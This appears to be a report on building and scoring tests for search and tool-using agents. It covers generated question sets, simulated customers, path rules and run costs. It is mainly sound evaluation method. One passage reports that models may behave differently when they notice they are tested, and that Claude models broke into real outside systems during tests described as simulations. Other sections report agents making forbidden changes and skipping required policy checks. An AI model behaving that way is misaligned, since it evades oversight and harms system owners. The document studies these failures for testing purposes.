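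These results show that the generated sets leave more room for improvement, but the gap between 91% and 12% exaggerates how much harder the questions are. The human questions in both collections cite one document each. Among the generated questions, 72 of 100 on RepLiQA and 50 of 100 on TechQA cite more than one, so each system has more chances to miss something. The researchers name this and the smaller overlap in wording as likely causes, but did not test them separately. Scores for how well the systems quoted the right text were not consistently lower on the generated sets. The best system scored 0.47 on generated RepLiQA questions and 0.75 on human ones, but on TechQA it did slightly better on the generated set, scoring 0.52 against 0.47.

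The 12 comparisons overlap, and the researchers did not adjust their intervals for the number of comparisons. A stricter test counted how many of the 15 pairs of agents a sample of 100 questions would reliably distinguish. The count was eight on each generated set, three on human TechQA and four on human RepLiQA. The generated sets still had a clear advantage, although several pairs were close to the cutoff.

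A larger objection, which Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, is that a test can rank models in the expected order without being valid. On the human TechQA questions, one agent program scored 0.47 with Haiku, the smallest model, and 0.45 with Opus, the largest. This could be noise, or the larger model may have no advantage on questions like these. If the shop's customers mostly ask simple questions about the return period, a test set full of chained questions could lead the shop to pay for a larger model that its customers don't need. CoverSynth's personas are model-generated and may not match real users, and the study did not compare CoverSynth's questions with real traffic.

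### Agreement with human test sets

A direct way to check a synthetic test is to see whether it ranks systems in the same order as one written by people. Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) did this in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, using two public datasets and two sets of real questions about a software company's products. Each dataset had 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote 100 more from the same documents. The researchers deliberately used a simple prompt and did not filter the generated questions.

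They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of systems:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Four systems form six pairs, so if only one pair is ordered differently in the two rankings, the value is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

In the first experiment, four systems used the same answering model but different search settings. They passed it at most one, five or ten passages, and one of the ten-passage versions also accepted weak matches. The two test sets mostly agreed:

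| How the answers were scored | Mean tau over four datasets |
|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences with the reference) | 0.84 |
| ROUGE (shared words, with more weight on completeness) | 0.67 |
| Similarity of meaning to the reference | 0.67 |
| Context precision (a model's rating of how well the search ranked the passages) | 0.08 |

Context precision was high at every setting on the synthetic questions, because the first passage usually contained the whole answer. A single passage was often not enough on most of the human sets, so a team that relied on the synthetic result might let its agent read too few passages.

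In the second experiment, the researchers kept the search the same and varied the answering model, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model. The synthetic and human results no longer agreed reliably. Some combinations of dataset and score still gave a moderate or strong correlation, but several gave a low or negative one, so the model that scored higher on the synthetic set sometimes scored lower on the human set.

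van Elburg and colleagues suggest two causes. The synthetic questions were generally more specific than the human ones and allowed fewer kinds of good answer, which probably matters more when models with different writing styles compete. GPT-4o had also written the questions and reference answers, which may have favoured its own style. The reference answers cannot be the whole explanation, because the rankings also disagreed on scores that do not use them.

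The first experiment may have been an easy case, because more passages usually led to better scores on both sets, and a rough test can detect that. The study is small, its models are now old, and the researchers did not test statistical significance because they had so few systems. The results support cautiously using generated questions to tune a search tool, but give little reason to trust them for choosing a model.

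### Bias toward the model that wrote the test

Three other studies from 2025 examined whether a model does better on tests it wrote itself. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding. The study divided each model's score on its own test by the average score of a group of models on that test, did the same for a human-written test, and subtracted the second ratio from the first. The difference averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. A model that matched the group's average on the human-written mathematics test would therefore score about 10% above the group's average on its own test.

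Wrong reference answers explained 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The choice of topics came next, and writing style contributed least. In the shop example, if a model misreads passage 1 and writes a reference answer that counts the 30 days from the order date, an agent that uses the same model may make the same mistake and pass, while an agent that counts correctly from delivery fails. Before any correction, another model marked about 12% of the answers in the generated mathematics tests as wrong.

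The effect of style depends on the language. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 to write texts for a translation test. They compared each model's rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two models' tests. For texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara, each model ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places better on its own test, even though a separate program scored the translations. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. The models wrote repetitive text in these languages, and each seemed to handle its own repetition best.

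The advantage mostly disappeared with English texts. Xu and colleagues also tested open-ended chat prompts in English and Korean, and describe the bias on these as near zero. That is accurate for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places too high in both languages.

Search systems show a similar pattern. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) studied systems from a 2023 search competition with 82 queries. People wrote 51 of them, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older model, wrote 13. Systems tended to score higher on the generated queries, and those that used GPT models gained particularly on the ones GPT-4 wrote. The systems' rankings changed less than their scores. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 18 queries came from GPT-4.

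So a team should avoid using the same model to write the test, take it and judge the answers. CoverSynth's results cannot show whether it has this bias, because a GPT model wrote its questions and every agent in the study used Claude. Using several models to write the questions also helps. In the mathematics tests, Yuan and colleagues first corrected the topics, wording and answers of individual questions, which reduced the bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. Combining the tests from several models then reduced it to 0.022, partly because each model's own questions made up a smaller share of the combined test. For documentation in English, wrong reference answers are probably the larger risk, and a person can find many of them by checking a sample against the source.

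### What real questions add

A generated question may have a correct answer but still be one that nobody asks. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) describe building a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw and testing its search with two sets of questions. Google's Gemini Notebook generated the first set, 1,851 questions, from the faculty's documents. The second set came from a survey of 89 students, who gave 322 questions that they had recently needed to ask.

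| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share of questions on the three most-used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Questions with no single source page | 0% | 49% |
| Correct page among the first five search results | 82–90% | 53–55% |

The last row and the shares in the second row cover only the 165 student questions that had a source page. The size of the sets does not explain the difference. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, and the best search method scored at least 82% on every sample.

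On the generated questions, searching by keywords and meaning together scored higher than searching by meaning alone. On the students' questions, the combined method scored 52.7% against 54.5%, and took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6. The researchers describe this as a reversal of the ranking, but the gap is only three questions out of 165, so it is safer to say that the combined method brought no improvement. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most popular pages would also have scored 54.5%.

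Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, found a similar effect at the Danish National Encyclopedia when they tested whether a language model should expand each query before the search. The best expansion method found documents for 86.4% of real queries, against 72.2% for the best ordinary search, a gain of 14.2 percentage points. On one set of generated queries, the gain was 32.9 points. The method increased the average response time from 37 seconds to 96.

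The set with the 32.9-point gain consisted of generated questions that a model had rewritten as short keyword phrases, so shortening the questions did not make them behave like real ones. Hussain and Nielbo summarize their result with a wider contrast, in which over 90% of generated queries appear to need a language model's help but only 27.8% of real ones do. Those two figures probably measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which ordinary search found nothing. The paper's other numbers imply that ordinary search found something for about 60% of the generated keyword phrases, so the comparable share would be about 40%.

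Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions from intended users before release. Comparing the length and topics of these questions with those of the generated ones doesn't require reference answers. The shop could use questions from old customer emails, after removing personal data. A survey is a reasonable substitute, although people may write shorter questions in a survey than to a support agent.

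A small test set can reliably detect only large differences. If an agent answers about half of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 10 percentage points either way. A hundred questions are therefore enough to detect a fall from 85% to 54%, but far too few to distinguish 52.7% from 54.5%. Generated questions can still make the set large enough for a detailed comparison, while the real ones show how much weight each topic deserves.

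For example, suppose the shop's generated set has equal numbers of questions about return periods and postage, and the agent gets 90% of the return questions and 50% of the postage questions right. The plain average is 70%. If four out of five real questions are about postage, the weighted score is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%.

Weighting cannot help with subjects that the generator never covered. In Warsaw, 7.5% of the students' questions were about the academic calendar, but none of the 1,851 generated questions were. Other students wanted live information or details of their own situation, which no page contained. For the shop, "Where is my refund?" is probably a question of this kind, because the policy doesn't contain the answer and the agent has to look up the order.

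## Generating tasks for agents that use tools

A question and a reference answer cannot test whether an agent acts correctly, because it can write "Your refund is on its way" without calling any tool. A task for an agent that acts needs five parts:

| Part | In the refund case |
|---|---|
| Starting database | Order 1042: one lamp for $40, delivered nine days ago, not refunded |
| Tools | Working copies of the shop's four tools, connected to a test database and a test mailbox |
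| Policy | Refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a policy check before every refund |
| User with a goal | A customer who wants the money back and knows the order number |
| Expected final state | One refund of $40 on order 1042, and no other order changed |

The test must also use a fixed date as today's date. Otherwise the lamp gets older each time the team runs the test, and after three weeks the correct action changes from a refund to a refusal.

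### How τ²-bench builds and scores a task

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, extended τ-bench's airline and retail tests with a telecom domain in which the customer has tools too. The agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode on a simulated phone. They built the domain in five stages:

1. A model wrote a specification of the business, then the database, the agent's tools and tests for the code. People corrected the code until it passed.
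2. They built the customer's phone and its tools in the same way.
3. They defined small problems, each with three kinds of function. An initialization function creates the problem (airplane mode on), a solution function fixes it (toggle airplane mode), and an assertion function checks the result (the phone has service).
4. A program combined these problems into 2,285 tasks. It confirmed that every assertion held after the full solution, and that the task stayed unsolved until the last solution step. The benchmark uses 114 of the tasks.
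5. A model wrote the agent's policy from the finished tasks, and people revised all the material together.

Each task can use any of five scoring criteria: the final database, assertions about the final state, statements about the conversation, information the agent had to give the customer, and required tool calls. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an agent passes a task in the airline and retail domains if the final database is correct and the agent gave the customer the required information. The telecom domain uses only the assertions about the final state, so an agent that skips a policy step but repairs the phone still passes.

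The researchers also tested the agent without a customer, giving it the customer's tools and a written description of the problem. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher than in the normal test, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Both models are old now, but the comparison is still useful for separating trouble with the task from trouble with the conversation.

### Working backward from a valid tool sequence

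In τ²-bench's telecom domain, the solution exists before anyone writes the customer's request. A team can build most tasks in this order. For the shop it would work like this:

1. Choose a valid sequence of calls: `get_order` → `check_policy` → `issue_refund`, all for order 1042.
2. Run the sequence on a copy of the starting database and save the result as the expected final state.
3. Have a model write a request that requires those calls, such as "The lamp doesn't suit the room. Can I have my money back?"
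4. Check that the request has only one correct outcome. If the customer has bought two lamps, it doesn't say which one to refund.
5. Remove each call in turn and run the rest again. Without `issue_refund`, the final database is wrong. Without `check_policy`, it is still right, so the task needs a separate check for that call.

The reference answer comes from running code, which avoids many of the errors models make when they write answers from documentation. But a successful run shows only that the calls work. If the developer has misread the refund policy, the saved state will contain the same mistake, so a person should still check each sequence of calls against the policy.

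*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) describes several ways to make a task harder. The user can change the goal partway through or give a wrong detail, and the agent may have to edit existing records instead of only creating new ones. The number of available tools can also vary, from 30 to more than 500 in the paper's system. In the shop, the customer might leave out the order number, or claim that the lamp came last week when the database shows it came 60 days ago. Changing one thing at a time makes the likely cause of a new failure easier to see. People checked and corrected all 258 of the benchmark's main generated tasks.

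A generator that starts from successful refunds will never produce a case where the agent should refuse, so the developer has to create those cases separately. For the shop, the developer keeps the request the same but changes the delivery date to 60 days ago. The valid sequence is now `get_order` → `check_policy`, and the database should end up unchanged. An agent that crashes immediately would also leave the database unchanged, so the task must require the policy check and an explanation to the customer as well.

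Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, a comparison of scoring methods on τ²-bench, names the four possible outcomes:

| | Agent issues the refund | Agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered nine days ago | Correct action | Missed action |
| Delivered 60 days ago | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

An agent that refuses every request would pass the test in the second row but fail the one in the first. The shop should also test day 30 and day 31, which would reveal a mistake in counting the days. Without extra safeguards, Im's agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. A test set containing only permitted requests would have missed all of these forbidden changes.

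### Tasks from written procedures

Many companies already have written procedures, and these can supply both the task and the criteria for scoring it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SkillForgeBench*, published in October 2026, start from "skills", which are files of instructions that teach an agent to do one kind of work. They collected more than 50,000 from public repositories and ended with 842 tasks, each from a different skill, in fields from software to finance. GPT-5.5 did the generation:

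1. It listed the input files that a skill needs and searched the web for real ones. It also collected forum posts from people who wanted that kind of help.
2. It sorted the files into material to edit, background to read, and evidence that gives away the correct result. The agent under test never receives the evidence.
3. It wrote a request in the style of the forum posts and packaged the files in an isolated Linux container.
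4. A reference agent attempted the task twice, once with the skill and once without. A model compared the two runs and drafted pass-or-fail criteria.
5. Two experts split compound criteria, removed superficial ones and clarified the rest.

Completion criteria apply to the finished files, and process criteria apply to the steps the agent took. A sample of 100 tasks had about eight of each per task. The loose score is the share of criteria passed, while the strict score counts a task only if every criterion passes. The table gives three of the eight models, as average percentages:

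| Model | Completion, loose | Completion, strict | Process, strict | Completion, strict, without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.7 | 40.9 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 28.7 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0 | 12.6 | 2.4 | 6.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude that loose scores hide large differences in reliability. The strict scores are more relevant to a company if a person must redo the work whenever the agent misses a requirement. But much of the drop from loose to strict scores comes from requiring the agent to pass every criterion at once. An agent that passed each of eight independent criteria 85.7% of the time would pass all eight only 29% of the time, which is lower than Opus's actual 40.9%.

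The test's design also accounts for part of the skill's measured benefit, because the criteria came from differences between runs with and without the skill. Some process criteria go beyond what is necessary for a correct result. In a published example about nickel supply, the agent must track its work through ordered phases. A company should keep such a criterion only if its own procedure requires that order.

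The percentages also depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.5, the main judge, agreed with people on about 96% of 941 decisions. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same 50 tasks, Opus's strict completion score with the skill fell from 52% to 30%. Both judges ranked the three models they scored in the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than the scores. Li and colleagues left GPT models out of the comparison because GPT-5.5 had written the tasks.

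### Simulated users

A fixed script of customer messages stops making sense as soon as the agent asks something unexpected. Most of these tests therefore use a second model to play the customer. Its prompt contains a persona, a goal and private facts. For the 60-day lamp, it might have these:

- **Persona:** writes short messages and is slightly impatient.
- **Goal:** get the money back, but accept a refusal once the agent explains it.
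- **Private facts:** the order number is 1042, to be given only when the agent asks. The customer believes the 30 days started when the box was opened.

The simulator can also make mistakes. Annotators who read τ²-bench conversations found error rates of 47% for airline customers, 40% for retail and 16% for telecom. The rates for critical errors, which make the task impossible, were 13%, 12% and 6%. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower telecom rate to the customer's tools, which let the simulator read the phone's status instead of inventing it.

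### Comparing simulated users with people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that simulated the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. A team that upgrades its customer simulator between two tests could therefore mistake the effect of the upgrade for an improvement in its agent.

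They then asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks the agent had never solved in five simulated runs to tasks it had solved every time. By design, the simulated average was 50%. With US participants the average was 45.2%, but the results for individual levels differed much more from simulation. The agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and 39.0% of those it had solved 60% of the time.

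Some of the first difference is probably due to chance. A task that fails five times in a row may have been unlucky, and would do better on new runs with the same simulator. This effect explains less of the fall from 60% to 39%, although each level has only three tasks.

The agent also succeeded less often with some groups. It succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Testing with a single simulated customer produces only one average, so it cannot reveal these differences.

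*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison, between 31 simulators and 451 people. The people played the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Most general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates than people did. These simulators tended to provide details early, stay polite, and cooperate after the agent's mistakes. As a simulator, GPT-4o used polite wording in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% for people.

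The same study found a problem with τ-bench's scoring. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that the automatic check had marked as failures. Some participants were surely wrong, since they could not see the database, but the check also rejects valid solutions that differ from the reference.

In both studies, people were paid to pursue a goal the researchers had set, whereas real customers can lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between a sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the real history and asked for the customer's next message. A model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

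The simulated messages were 0.09 points too close to buying for customers who eventually paid, and 0.40 points too close for those who did not. Non-buyers showed resistance in 25.1% of real messages but only 13.5% of simulated ones. Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This cut the average error to a fifth of its previous size, but the difference between buyers and non-buyers hardly changed.

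Chen concludes that prompting cannot fix the problem. But even a perfect simulator would show some difference between the two groups, because it sees only the history, while the real customer's next message also reflects private reasons for buying or leaving. The average error is better evidence against the simulator, and the new prompt removed most of it. The result also comes from sales, where customers have less reason to keep talking than someone who wants a refund, although some customers seeking refunds will still give up if the agent asks too many questions.

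### Proposed remedies

Prompts alone have given mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking for less politeness narrowed the gap for some groups. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a simulator's prompt to reflect their findings and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features became more human, but overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

Another approach is to train the simulator on real conversations. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (Veyret, Brabant and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on about 88,000 support chats from a telecom company. Sixteen volunteers compared whole conversations and rated the best model's almost as realistic as real ones, and much more realistic than those of GPT-4o mini, which had only a prompt. But a program trained to detect generated conversations still identified the best model's with 97.7% accuracy. The study did not test whether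 an agent's success with the new simulators predicts its success with people.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a simulator against a detector that it keeps retraining. The simulator scored 46.2% on the paper's main measure, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator, but real users still scored more than 30 points higher. *MIMESIS* (2026) instead trains simulators on 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, and reports that this makes them agree more closely with people.

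A user simulator can lower an agent's score without being more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites agents' lower scores with specially trained user models as a sign that cooperative simulators had been hiding the agents' weaknesses. But one such model, UserLM-8B, did worse than most general models in a comparison by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. They attribute the lower success rates with these user models to the models' poor ability to follow instructions.

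The measures of realism need testing too. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave a simulator ten deliberate faults, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent, and checked whether existing measures scored it lower. Three earlier sets of measures each detected five or six of the faults. The behavioural measure from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* detected none, so a high score on it is weak evidence that a simulator is sound. None of the four detected the favouritism, which could change the winner when agents are compared.

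Their own set of measures detected all ten faults. It compares how agents rank, how users behave as a group, and how closely each simulated user follows the real one. However, they designed the set after finding these gaps, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell. None of the six simulators they tested was best in all three areas.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues give the most practical advice for a shop, which is to run the full test with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. The shop should also keep the simulator's model and prompt fixed between versions of the agent. *MM-ToolSandBox* adds a judge that checks whether the simulated user behaved coherently, which could help the shop find runs to discard.

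### Realism and isolation

A model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested, and strong models have stopped work when tool results looked fake. Orders from "Test User" at identical prices are an obvious clue. To make the test data realistic, the shop can copy the structure and irregularities of its real records, replace the personal data, and keep dates and amounts consistent across tools.

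Even a realistic test must not be able to affect production systems. Each run needs its own copy of the database, or a refund in one run will change the starting state of the next. `issue_refund` should call a fake payment service, and `send_email` should write to a local mailbox. The test environment should contain no live passwords or keys, and the expected final state should be stored where the agent cannot read it.

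Agents that can run code need stronger limits. Ma and colleagues reject unsafe code before it runs, restrict its use of files, system calls and memory while it runs, and cap its time and output.

The shop should block outside connections in the network itself, because telling a model that it is in a simulation does not isolate it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests described to them as simulations, because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Before each round, the shop should run a script from inside the test environment to confirm that the environment cannot reach the live database, the payment provider or the internet.

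## Measuring tool calls, outcomes, cost and latency by rule

Once a test case has a reference, code can compare a run with it and return the same result every time, without calling a model. It can check which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments, and what changed in the database. It can also add up the tokens used and the time taken. It can't judge whether an email was tactful, and a badly written rule can produce the same wrong result every time.

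### Four scores for tool calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) defines four scores, each from 0 to 1, that compare an agent's tool calls with a reference sequence. The paper uses them as a fixed standard for testing LLM judges, but a team can also apply them directly to an agent. For the refund run, the reference is `get_order` → `check_policy` → `issue_refund`, and the agent called `get_order` → `issue_refund` → `send_email`.

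| Score | Formula | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 1 − (extra tools + missing tools) / expected tools, with a minimum of 0 | 1 − (1 + 1) / 3 = 1/3 |
| Sequence | Positions where both sequences have the same tool / expected calls | 1/3 |
| Coverage | Expected tools that the agent called / expected tools | 2/3 |
| Argument structure | Average mark over the agent's calls | (1 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 2/3 |

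Tool selection and coverage count each tool once, however often the agent calls it. For argument structure, a call scores 1 if it has the same argument names as the reference call to that tool, 0.5 if it has all of those names plus extra ones, and 0 if a name is missing or the reference never uses the tool. The refund run scores 2/3, assuming the argument names for `get_order` and `issue_refund` match the reference. `send_email` scores 0 because it isn't in the reference.

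Applying the formulas to a few other runs shows their limits:

| Run | Tool selection | Sequence | Coverage | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` → `check_policy` → `issue_refund` → `send_email` | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| `check_policy` → `get_order` → `issue_refund` | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| `get_order` → `issue_refund` → `check_policy` | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| `get_order` → `check_policy` → `issue_refund` → `issue_refund` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

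An agent that refunds the customer twice gets full marks, but one that does everything right and then sends a harmless email loses points. Checking the policy before looking up the order gets the same score as checking it after paying the refund, even though checking the policy first is fine if the customer has already given the order number. The argument score also ignores values, so a $400 refund for a $40 lamp would lose no points.

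Verma and colleagues had a person review the scores on each of 120 difficult cases. The reviewers agreed with 92.5% of the scores for tool selection, 82.5% for arguments, 97.5% for sequence and 98.3% for coverage. They saw each score before deciding, which may have raised these figures. About 16 of the 21 disagreements over arguments involved arguments that the tool's definition allowed but the reference call did not use. In one benchmark case, an agent had to calculate how unusual a payment's time and amount were and then combine the two results. It did the first two calculations in the opposite order from the reference and scored 0.33 for sequence, although neither calculation depended on the other.

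The four scores can therefore help a team see where a new version has drifted from the reference across many cases, but they are a poor way to decide whether a single run passes.

### Comparing final states

A final-state check ignores the agent's steps and compares the database after its run with the database that the reference calls produce. The simplest method compares fingerprints of the two entire databases, but it fails a run over irrelevant differences, such as automatically generated refund IDs. For the lamp, it is better to check only that order 1042 has one $40 refund and that no other order changed.

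Checking only the final state also misses damage that the agent has repaired. If the agent refunds the wrong order and then reverses the payment, the database may end up correct even though another customer received money and then lost it. Comparing the agent's writes (the calls that changed data) with the expected ones catches this. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) counts a run as having a wrongful write if the agent made any write outside the expected set. Two writes match if they have the same tool name and the same arguments after conversion to a standard form, so that "40" and "40.00" count as equal. Im uses a cruder version that checks only whether the task required a write and whether one occurred.

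Rules about results can reject a lot of good work, especially when the result is text. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by web agents, which operate a browser, on five benchmarks, and had experts judge whether each run succeeded. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8%, so about five in six of the runs they passed were real successes. Their recall was only 55.9%, so they failed nearly half of the runs the experts considered successful. In one task, a user asks for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence fails.

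The errors did not affect all models equally. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of ordinary websites, the success rates were:

| Model | According to experts | According to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% |

Under the rules, Claude scored 24 percentage points lower than it did with the experts, and Qwen only 4 points lower. The rules also placed Qwen above GPT-4o, the reverse of the experts' ranking. These models are old, but the fault is in the rules, and newer models can also trigger it by answering in full sentences. The shop's database check is less prone to this problem because it compares a refund's amount and order number, not its wording.

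Searching for a phrase anywhere in the reply would fix the Acadia case, but it would also pass "It isn't Acadia National Park". In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, experts reviewed 496 verdicts from four tool-calling benchmarks and disagreed with 92 of them (18.5%). Two of the benchmarks use LLM judges, so that rate does not describe rules alone. The rule-based faults included phrase searches of this kind, wrong references, overly exact state comparisons, and "trajectory lock-in", where a benchmark accepts only the route in its reference.

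### Rules about the path

A path assertion requires or forbids something specific in the trace and ignores everything else. The shop could use these:

| Kind of rule | Assertion | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Required order | The agent received a `check_policy` result for this order before it requested `issue_refund` | Fail |
| Forbidden call | No `issue_refund` after `check_policy` has refused that order | Pass |
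| Repeated call | No more than one successful `issue_refund` per order | Pass |
| Argument value | The refund equals the amount in the order record | Pass |

The refund run passes the second rule only because there was no policy result for the agent to disobey. A rule that the agent must obey a check needs another rule requiring the agent to run that check.

The wording of the first rule matters because a model can request several tools in one reply. If it requests `check_policy` and `issue_refund` together, the application may well run the policy check first, and the trace would pass a rule that compares only the start times of the two tool spans. But the model requested the refund before it received the result of the check. The code should confirm that the `check_policy` span ended before the `chat` span that requested the refund began. It should also match the order numbers, so that a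 check on one order doesn't count for a refund on another.

Much of a real policy needs this kind of rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026) found that 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy can't be verified from a call's arguments alone, because they depend on the conversation or an earlier lookup. But according to *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), only 4.7% of the airline requirements and 3.6% of the retail ones prescribe an ordered procedure, compared with 54.0% in telecom, where the agent has to work through a troubleshooting manual. For airline and retail, a few rules that require one step before another will usually be enough, and the agent can otherwise take any route.

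The order of tool calls can matter even when each call is correct. In one airline task, the reference solution upgrades a basic-economy ticket and then changes its flights, because the policy doesn't allow flight changes on basic-economy tickets. An agent in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* tried to change the flights first, and a rule in the running system blocked it. Comparing final states would probably not have distinguished the two orders.

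That paper also replayed the benchmark's 49 reference writes in order against its rules, which blocked none of them. Any team can easily run this test. If a rule rejects a reference run, either the rule or the reference is wrong.

### Correct results reached without checking

Other agents, like the shop's, sometimes reach the correct final state by luck. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks to cancel a flight booked "this morning" with an airline that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels the flight without checking when it was booked. If the customer was telling the truth, the final database is still correct.

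The researchers, who work at IBM, look for such cases in finished runs as follows:

1. A program called ToolGuard uses a model to turn the written policy into guard functions, which are pieces of code that decide whether a given write is allowed.
2. For every write in the trace, the detector runs the matching guard with the same arguments.
3. Whenever the guard has to look something up, the detector searches the earlier tool results for that information. It accepts the information from any tool but never from the customer's messages.
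4. If the information is missing and the final state is nevertheless correct, the detector reports a near miss.

On a corrected version of τ²-bench, six models each attempted the 50 airline tasks four times. Near misses occurred in 8% to 17% of the runs in which the agent changed data. Some of those runs ended in the wrong state, so the share among correct runs must be higher. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, changed data in 144 of its 200 runs but reached the correct state in about 78 of the 200. However, the lookup that agents skipped most often was `get_flight_status`, one of two tools that the researchers had added to the benchmark.

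Kang and colleagues found more skipped lookups with a newer model, GPT 5.4. In its successful runs, 25.4% of the writes in the airline domain and 47.6% of those in retail lacked a lookup that the policy required. These are shares of writes, not of runs, so they are not directly comparable with the 8% to 17%. In telecom the same check found no missing lookups, but this meant very little because the check could not detect the steps that the customer carries out on the phone. When the researchers compared the telecom runs with procedural rules they had written from the policy and the manual, only 28 of the plain agent's 79 successful runs had followed the procedure.

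Two path checks can also give different results for the refund run. If the order record contains the delivery date, `get_order` gave the agent all the information it needed to apply the 30-day limit. A detector that checks only whether the agent had the facts would then pass the run, but a rule that requires a `check_policy` call would fail it. The stricter rule is right here because the shop's instructions require the call.

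Models can help write such rules. *Willful Disobedience* describes a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompts and then checks traces against them. The results depend heavily on how well the model writes them. One of the IBM researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand, and the search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched every label. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every near miss, but about 60% of its reports were false alarms.

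Rules can also be too strict. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard's published guards as a live filter on airline tasks. Success rose from 86.5% to 96.9% on requests the agent should refuse, but fell from 43.3% to 21.2% on requests it should carry out. The shop should therefore test each new rule on both the nine-day and the 60-day lamp.

### Calculating the cost of a run

Cost and latency need no judge, because the trace already contains the token counts and the times. The cost of a run is

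(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price) + any charges for tools

The four model calls in the refund run used a total of 13,800 input tokens and 500 output tokens. At invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input costs $0.0276 and the output $0.0050, for a total of $0.0326.

Most of that input is the same conversation sent again. If the first model call reads 3,000 tokens and each later call reads 300 more than the one before, *n* calls read 3,000*n* + 150*n*(*n* − 1) tokens in total. Four calls read 13,800 tokens and 20 calls read 117,000, so five times as many calls use about 8.5 times as much input. When an agent takes unnecessary steps, its cost therefore rises faster than its number of steps.

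Caching removes much of this expense. If each call can reuse everything that the previous call read, then 9,900 of the 13,800 tokens come from the cache. Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price:

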